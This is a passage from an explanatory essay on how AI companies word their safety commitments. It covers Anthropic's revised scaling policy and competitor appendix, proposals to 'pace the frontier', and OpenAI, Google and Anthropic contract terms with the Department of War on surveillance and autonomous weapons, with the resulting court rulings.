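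Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an accompanying post. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Governments had also been slow to act, and some of the safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The think tank RAND considers security that would stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

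Anthropic could have kept its commitment and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them. That would have produced interpretive drift, and Anthropic rejected the option because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. Instead, it revised the commitment openly, so anyone could criticize the change.

### What Anthropic promises now

Some of Anthropic's commitments don't depend on what its competitors do. For example, it will keep its ASL-3 protections and publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It lists stronger safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix on competitors sets out when Anthropic will follow those recommendations itself.

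| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises to do |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
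| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a rival that is close behind and isn't careful, or whose care Anthropic can't judge. In those cases, the appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay. Yet this is what people usually mean by a race, and it is when being careful puts a company at the greatest disadvantage.

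The standard of proof widens the gap. Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that nobody is close or "strong evidence" that every close competitor is careful, and it expects that it often won't have enough information to tell. Suppose strong evidence means being 90% sure. In the example, Dogwood gains from being careful once it is 67% sure that Elm is being careful. Between 67% and 90%, being careful would be in Dogwood's interest, but a clause like Anthropic's wouldn't require it.

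Two companies can adopt the same wording and still race. Suppose Dogwood and Elm both promise to match their competitors' safeguards once they have strong evidence that those competitors are careful. If neither publishes information about its safeguards, neither gets that evidence, and both can race without breaking their promise. If both publish, both may have to be careful. The wording allows either result, so one of them has to publish first. Anthropic says it intends to invest in demonstrations of safety that others can read. Its risk reports may do more to prevent a race than the appendix does, because they give rivals some of the evidence they would need.

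The promise to match a competitor's better safeguard follows from what Anthropic calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. So a company can sincerely oppose a race and still conclude that it should be in front. OpenAI's Charter reached a similar conclusion, saying that the company must be on the cutting edge because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

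### Critics of the change

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organization GovAI, reacted badly to version 3.0 at first and then became more positive. They worried mainly that Anthropic would become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, deploying such a model would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. A pause would also have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, which might have prompted others to act. A report in which Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies deployment would not have the same effect.

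They also feared that other companies, many of which had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. If collective action really was the problem, they argued, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the exception in the footnote, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also stressed that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguard.

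This is a fair defense of Anthropic's honesty, but another of their observations matters more for the wording. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to the same conduct if everyone knew what every lab was doing. But when nobody knows, which is most of the time, only the old wording required strong safeguards.

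### Later versions and the threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic added to the appendix that it "would strongly consider pausing" to improve safety even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic (2026) described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. That is accurate, but being free to pause is different from having promised to. An outsider who saw that Anthropic hadn't paused couldn't check whether it had strongly considered doing so.

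Anthropic also kept redefining "highly capable", the term that determines when its promises to delay apply. In February, a model counted if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant doubling AI progress itself. In the July version, 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the threshold is reached if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. That version was still the latest on the policy's web page when Anthropic (2026) updated the page on December 2.

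In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two years' gains into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic also decided not to count AI that only keeps progress steady. If the rate of progress would have halved without AI, and AI restores it to normal, the threshold isn't met, even though AI has doubled what the rate would have been. The company wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

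In November Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold anyway. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to an investor filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It said that the model itself didn't meet the threshold, though it wasn't certain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

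The appendix covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the determination may well satisfy the first half of the condition about being in the lead. The second half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which would be hard to find because OpenAI has publicly made an automated AI researcher one of its goals. Anthropic could therefore pass its most serious threshold without having to delay, unless it also had strong evidence that its competitors were careful. It would still have to do the work it promised unconditionally, such as keeping comprehensive logs of its AI development and analyzing them for problems.

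The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported, however, that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. This counts against the fear that Anthropic would never pause without a commitment. But Anthropic had no obligation to its competitors to delay and can stop delaying whenever it chooses, so they can't plan around it.

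### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat rivals

The other two leading developers have put similar conditions in their frontier safety frameworks. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system with weaker safeguards. It first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

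Google DeepMind's condition was much looser. In its February 2025 framework, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its decision to adopt them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a careless rival's rate 4. If OpenAI met its own conditions, it could lower its safeguards to 5 but would have to tell the public. Google DeepMind's condition sets no lower limit. OpenAI's promise is clearly better, but it still lets the most careless company set the standard for the others, the outcome Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause commitment.

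*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a proposal from the research organization Forethought, contains a similar exception. A lab would work out how fast it could safely advance and promise not to go faster, unless keeping that promise would make it fall behind "a demonstrably less cautious competitor". The word "demonstrably" helps because a lab that wants to speed up has to prove that its competitor is less cautious.

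| Text | Where the company starts | How rivals can change this | What it does if it can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | It competes | A careful rival close to AGI makes it stop and assist | Keeps competing |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2 (2024) | Strong safeguards | A careless rival may let it lower them | Keeps strong safeguards |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Strong safeguards | A careless rival may let it lower them, but not to the rival's level | Keeps strong safeguards |
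| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Recommended safeguards | It may not adopt them if others don't | Unclear |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (2026) | Existing safeguards | Careful rivals, or a clear lead, make it strengthen them | Keeps existing safeguards |

### "Pacing" in 2026

All of these conditions require a company to judge its rivals from the outside. In 2026, people at the same companies began asking for rules that would cover everyone at once, which they called "pacing".

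On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

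The letter asks the government to help build tools, but it doesn't ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described the tools as a way to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". People could sign whether they thought slowing down was already necessary or never would be.

People soon gave "pacing" different meanings. The introduction to the Institute for Progress's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* uses it for any intentional slowing of AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses it to mean controlling when anyone in a country, or in the world, develops AI above a specified level of capability. Altman said on a podcast, Axios reported, that companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. In his September essay *We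 Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses pacing to mean that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

These definitions lead to different duties. Under Altman's, a lab with a perfectly safe model might still have to wait for hospitals and banks to improve their security. Under Amodei's, the lab could go ahead once the evaluators were satisfied.

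### Amodei's plan for legislation

In his essay of November 30, Amodei rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed a law with five parts, which Stanton summarized:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
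- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with "roughly employee-like access".
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One way to do this is a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build its successors.
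- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three parts are mostly about finding out what companies are doing, which is what a lab in a stag hunt needs. The government's power to block training would help in a prisoner's dilemma too. The last part is the least definite, because a company couldn't tell whether it was complying unless a law stated a rate and a way to measure it.

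Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for everyone, according to The Straits Times, but Anthropic adopted one of 14 days for itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's position to proposing to slow from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

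Häggström assumed that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. Amodei replies that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

The two figures are consistent if Anthropic sees itself in Dogwood's position. It will wait two weeks alone, and two or three months if the law makes its rivals wait too. The 14-day promise is also one of the easier ones to check, at least for an evaluator inside the company, but it leaves some room for interpretation because it covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". A project to make models more reliable could count as safety research or capabilities research, depending on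 who describes it.

### OpenAI's capability limits

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would agree on the limits together and would need safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to this.

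Few people would refuse to sign that last sentence, because it doesn't define surrendering control. The limits could be much more precise. Pachocki had already suggested perplexity as the common metric, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between two equally likely fragments.

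OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of the results as "loss", the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would not pass a first limit until their monitoring of AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone.

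Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 with the company's figures and two main objections. One was that each lab measures loss on its own code, so the scales aren't comparable. Suppose Dogwood's programmers write tidy, repetitive code and Elm's don't. The same model might have a loss of 0.80 on Dogwood's code and 0.90 on Elm's. If the labs agreed not to go below 0.85, Dogwood would have to stop and Elm could carry on with an identical model. A shared test run by an outsider would solve this, but according to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks.

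Kaplan's other objection would remain even with a shared test. Perplexity measures a model after its first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Labs then improve the model through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss would treat them the same. Kaplan warned that labs under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

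Even with a perfect measure, Amodei's waiting period and OpenAI's limits would require different things. Suppose Elm always waits 90 days before a new model helps with research, but trains a much stronger model every four months. It keeps to the waiting period but may exceed the agreed limit. Dogwood stops at that limit until its monitoring is ready, but ignores the waiting period and puts its best model to work on new training methods from the first day. Each could say that it was pacing the frontier and accuse the other of racing, and both could endorse the employees' letter.

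## Weapons and surveillance: wording that borrows its meaning from law

No law yet defines "pacing", so AI companies must work out for themselves what it requires. Governments have long regulated weapons and surveillance, however, so a company can set a limit in these areas by referring to government rules instead of writing its own.

Terms such as "lawful" and "internationally accepted norms" are *borrowed standards*, because they take their content from an outside source.

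Suppose a company called Fir sells face recognition software and promises never to supply it for "unlawful surveillance". If the legislature then legalizes live face recognition in railway stations, Fir can sell to the station police it turned away a week earlier. What the promise forbids can also change while the law stays the same. Police lawyers might decide that scanning a crowd isn't a search and needs no warrant, and Fir might never hear about it. Or the software might improve. A law that lets the police keep a month of video has little effect on privacy when officers have to watch the footage themselves, but a large effect once Fir's software can identify everyone in it. Political scientists call this last kind of change drift, because the rule stays the same while the circumstances change.

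Fir still has good reasons to tie its limit to the law. Statutes and court decisions are much more detailed than anything Fir would write, judges can settle disputes about them, and the limit can tighten as well as loosen as the law changes. If the legislature bans face recognition, Fir has to stop selling it. But Fir would have to obey the law anyway, so its promise adds little except perhaps a right to drop a customer who breaks the law.

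### Google's list of applications it would not pursue

In 2018 Google was working with the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. Employees protested, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract (Fortune, 2026). That June the company published seven AI principles, which it called "concrete standards", and listed four kinds of application it would not design or deploy.

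In February 2025 Google replaced its AI principles with three broad tenets and dropped the list. Some of the old wording survived in the new principles, and some in *Responsible AI*, the Google post that announced them.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | Where the risk is material, Google will proceed "only where" it believes the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Google will assess "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks" |
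| Weapons | Google will not build technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people | No equivalent |
| Surveillance | Google will not build technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No equivalent |
| International law | Google will not build technologies whose purpose "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | Google will use oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" user goals, social responsibility and the same principles |
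| People's role | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |

Google kept the phrase "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" word for word but changed its role. Google used it in 2018 to define things it would refuse to build, and in 2025 as one of three aims for its internal procedures. The new sentence was still in use in September 2026, when it was captured by ConductAtlas, which keeps dated copies of company policies.

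Suppose a police force orders a system to identify members of a religious minority on street cameras. Under the 2018 list, Google had to refuse if the system's purpose contravened human rights principles. Under the 2025 sentence, Google could appoint someone to oversee the matches, set up a complaints process, and argue that these steps align the system with human rights. The sentence also includes "user goals" in its list of aims without ranking them, and this user's goal is to find members of the minority. Google's announcement is somewhat firmer because it promises that the company's work will "stay consistent with" the same human rights principles.

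The old list had gaps too. Fortune (2018) pointed out that Google hadn't specified which norms counted as "internationally accepted", and that the United States was rewriting many norms. The item on international law covered only a technology's purpose, so it might have allowed a general tool that a customer misused. Of the four items, the one on weapons depended least on governments, because Google had written the test and no government could change it.

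Google gave the "global competition taking place for AI leadership" as its main reason for the revision. It wrote that democracies should lead in AI, guided by values such as freedom and respect for human rights, and that companies and governments with these values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". It also noted that the G7 countries and international standards bodies had published their own frameworks since 2018.

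This is a reason to work with the armed forces of democracies, and so to drop the item on weapons, but it is a much weaker reason to drop the item on surveillance. A government that respects human rights should seldom need surveillance that violates international norms, so Google could have kept that item and still helped democracies lead.

*Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) called the remaining reference to human rights "almost meaningless". It acknowledged that some people might see the change as cosmetic, and asked Google to say which safeguards it would adopt instead. *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (Human Rights Watch) objected that Google hadn't explained how its products would "align with" human rights. It also said the old principles ruled out AI whose primary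 purpose is surveillance, but they had excluded only surveillance that broke international norms.

Human Rights Watch admitted that outsiders could not tell how far Google had followed the old list. But Google's workers had at least been able to cite the list when they objected to a project. In 2026 more than 600 of them wrote to the chief executive to oppose a contract for classified military work. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes their wish "to see AI benefit humanity", an aim that the managers who signed the contract could easily share.

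### The same two limits in two contracts

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, had a longer dispute with Anthropic. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Under the terms described in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

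In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused the department's terms on February 26. The next day, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously reserved for foreign companies. Hours later, OpenAI reached an agreement with the department. OpenAI had the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions, but it accepted use for "all lawful purposes".

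OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the company's limits and then quotes the contract, so a reader can compare the two.

| | Anthropic's limit | OpenAI's limit | What OpenAI's February contract ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | "Mass domestic surveillance" | "Mass domestic surveillance" | "Unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities" |
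| Weapons | "Fully autonomous weapons" | Using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" | Independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |

The first two columns are nearly identical. In the third, both limits depend on standards set elsewhere. "These authorities" refers to the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, and to various surveillance laws, orders and department directives.

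OpenAI's weapons clause depends largely on Directive 3000.09, one of the department's own policies. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not manual control of the weapon. A commander can judge when to launch a weapon that then selects its own targets. OpenAI's clause applies only where the rules require "human control", so it may exclude very little if read literally.

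The department can also rewrite the directive, as long as it notifies Congress within 30 days. OpenAI's contract cites the January 25, 2023 version in a sentence about testing weapons, but the clause on human control has no date.

OpenAI argued that its weapons limit would hold anyway, because its models would run only in the cloud and a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* reports that Anthropic had considered the same arrangement and rejected it, since drones in a combat zone can connect to distant data centers. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, made the same objection. An AI model can steer a drone remotely, just as a person can. Keeping models in the cloud therefore probably excludes only weapons that have to work without a connection.

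Anthropic's weapons limit isn't fixed either. Amodei objected that today's models are "simply not reliable enough", but wrote that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical for national defense. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, noticed that he had not ruled these weapons out. She also criticized OpenAI's use of the verb "direct", because a model could do most of the work inside an autonomous weapon without making the final decision.

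### Twenty million browsing histories

The two companies' surveillance limits differ most clearly on data that the government buys. Suppose an office in the Department of War buys the browsing histories of 20 million Americans from a data broker and has a model write a profile of each person's habits, contacts and political opinions, all lawfully.

The assumption is fairly realistic. Astral Codex Ten's guest authors concluded that agencies may analyze data they have bought largely as they like, apart from some phone location records that the Supreme Court protected in 2018. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it buys smartphone location data in bulk and thinks it needs no warrant. In 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA) confirmed that it buys browsing data.

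Until recently, the labor required for mass surveillance protected people more than the law did. If an analyst needs an hour to read one person's history, reading 20 million histories takes 10,000 analysts a full working year. A language model removes the need for that labor without any change in the law. Amodei gave this as Anthropic's reason for refusing a standard that borrows its meaning from law. Where such surveillance is legal, he wrote, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up".

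Under Anthropic's existing terms, the profiles would probably count as "mass surveillance of Americans", whether or not they were lawful. But thezvi points out in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that "domestic mass surveillance" isn't a standard term in American law. The department could have argued that reading data anybody can buy is not surveillance.

Anthropic seems to have seen this gap. According to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026), it asked for an explicit ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk, including data from brokers. It also offered to let the NSA use Claude on classified material the agency had collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. On the last day of talks, Hegseth's team was ready to delete phrases such as "as appropriate", which had weakened the department's promises in earlier drafts,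 but it still refused the ban on bulk collection. According to The Decoder, the talks failed over this issue.

OpenAI's February contract would probably have allowed the profiles. Transformer examined three phrases in the clause. The department might not regard data on sale as "private information". Monitoring might not count as "unconstrained" if it had any restriction at all, such as a limit on who may read the profiles. And "as consistent with these authorities" refers back to the laws that permit buying the data.

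OpenAI's staff disagreed at first. Boaz Barak, who works on safety there, wrote that the agreement did not permit bulk analysis of data from brokers, but couldn't point to a clause. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had no legal authority to do it. She later conceded that OpenAI couldn't stop an agency from buying such data, but maintained that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

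Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman asked the department to rework the contract after a public backlash. On March 2 OpenAI published two new sentences. The first begins "consistent with applicable laws" and bars "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second gives the department's understanding that the ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

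The new text was a real improvement because it names bought data and covers all domestic surveillance, not only mass surveillance. If the office in the example wants profiles of Americans as such, the amended contract seems to forbid them.

But the office might compile the same 20 million profiles and describe the project as a search for foreign spies that has to process everybody's records. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law, warns that "intentionally" can make compliance depend on how officials characterize a project rather than on what it does. She also thinks "consistent with applicable laws" refers to legal authorities that the department interprets.

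Google also signed a contract for classified work in 2026, allowing use for "any lawful purpose". eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes a clause, first reported by The Information, saying that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and ...". That condition could apply only to weapons, or to surveillance too. If it covers both, the office could have its profiles as long as a suitable person supervised the work. Google's spokesperson repeated the ambiguity in a statement about a "consensus" against both uses "without appropriate human oversight".

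| Wording | Does it allow the 20 million profiles? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's existing terms | Probably not | Whether reading bought data is "surveillance" |
| The ban Anthropic asked for | No | Whether the data are in bulk and about Americans |
| OpenAI, February 28 | Probably | Whether bought data are "private" and the monitoring is "unconstrained" |
| OpenAI, March 2 | Not if Americans are the target | What the office intends, or how it describes its intentions |
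| Google | Possibly | Whether "appropriate human oversight" makes mass surveillance acceptable |

Only the ban Anthropic asked for comes close to a decidable test, and the department never accepted it.

### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI relied on engineering as well as wording. It runs its models on cloud servers with what it calls a "safety stack", which includes programs called classifiers that screen how people use the model. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the department. OpenAI claimed this made its limits more enforceable than Anthropic's, and the California court's findings partly support that claim. The limits in Anthropic's terms for the department were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what officials asked Claude, or alter a model or shut it down once the department had it. The office in the example could have broken Anthropic's rule without Anthropic learning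 of it, whereas a classifier on OpenAI's servers might have caught the attempt.

The two parts of OpenAI's arrangement may conflict if the safety stack blocks something lawful. Tillipman asks which provision would win, and OpenAI hasn't published enough of the contract to answer. Hegseth's January memo told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman told his staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That depends as much on the department's willingness to tolerate the safety stack as on a contractual right. Google has even weaker technical safeguards because, according to Tom's Hardware, it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

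OpenAI also answered the worry that the government might change the law. It said the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. Astral Codex Ten's guest authors doubted this, because the clause permitting "all lawful purposes" mentions only "applicable law", with no date. Their legal expert considered OpenAI's reading highly unusual.

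Even if OpenAI is right about this, fixing the law at its 2026 content doesn't protect the browsing histories, because buying and analyzing them was already legal in 2026. Anthropic's complaint was that an old law can permit too much once the technology improves, and a fixed date only protects against new laws or directives.

OpenAI also argued that the negotiations had shown that the department "considers mass domestic surveillance illegal" and had no plans for it. If officials use the term only for illegal surveillance, the first claim is true by definition and doesn't settle whether the 20 million profiles count. Astral Codex Ten's guest authors give an example of how far official usage can differ from ordinary usage. A director of national intelligence, asked under oath whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans, answered no. The agency had the data, but it used "collecting"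 only to mean searching its databases.

### The government's case

Hegseth said publicly that the department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic's terms "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". He also said the company had expected officials to call it in real time for permission for an exception.

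One serious democratic argument is that voters elect the people who make the law and command the armed forces, but they did not elect Amodei. OpenAI partly agreed, and Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". Michael also objected on practical grounds that losing access to public databases would hurt military readiness.

The argument is weaker because the department's own lawyers, not elected legislators, first decide what counts as lawful in each case. A supplier who disagrees can usually only cancel the contract or bring a claim, and either remedy comes after the profiles exist. Congress has also never passed a law on how the department uses AI models. Suppliers also commonly restrict how the government may use their products. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) calls this "basic procurement law".

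The department accepted OpenAI's sentence about bought data within days of refusing Anthropic's version. A Pentagon official told Axios this showed that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Tillipman's explanation is that OpenAI's structure leaves the interpretation to the government and removes the risk that a supplier might disable the system during an operation. Both explanations could be true, since the department may have had no plans to profile Americans and still have wanted to decide what counts as profiling.

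### The supply-chain-risk rulings

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the department had relied on two laws that define "supply chain risk" differently. The older law, Section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function.

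In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation on March 26. On April 8, a panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined to suspend the second while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the panel weighed what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military supplies during a war.

In her full ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process, and had no evidence that the company would sabotage anything. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract with the comment "I think we are very close here". Lin also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic.

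The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the definition in the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic had argued that it can't switch Claude off remotely. The judges replied that it shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't use old versions forever. They also rejected the free speech claim because, in their view, the department had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions about regulation.

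The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. The two rulings therefore don't conflict on what a supply chain risk is, though they disagree about why the department acted. Anthropic was a risk under one law's definition but not the other's, on largely the same facts. When a company borrows a term from law, its meaning can depend heavily on which law it comes from.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed alongside "sabotage", must mean something deceptive, and that the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, suppliers now have a strong reason not to write their own limits and to settle for "lawful".

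On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would settle how far the government can go against a supplier that refuses "all lawful uses", but probably not whether those uses include profiling 20 million Americans from data that is for sale, because neither court has had to decide that.

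## Measuring what signatories did with the same sentences

A close reading of contracts can show how two or three companies differ over one phrase, but comparing 16 companies on a whole document takes a more systematic method. Researchers split the text into clauses, write a test for each one, gather evidence about each company and use it to score each company. They also check whether people who score separately reach the same results, because frequent disagreement means the tests are still vague.

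The choice of test can decide which companies pass. Alder and Birch both promised to "share our safety research with other developers". In 2022 Alder published its papers, while Birch gave three rivals a closed briefing. Alder passes and Birch fails if the test is whether a company published safety research that year, but the results reverse if the test is whether it told rivals something that wasn't already public. Both tests give clear answers and are reasonable readings of the promise, so a company's score depends partly on the researcher's interpretation.

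### An early comparison of 24 companies

Comparing only the wording of principles makes companies look more alike than they are. In *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, De Laat (2021) searched the web for companies that built their own AI and had publicly committed to principles for it, and found 24. Nineteen had their own principles, and the other five had joined the Partnership on AI.

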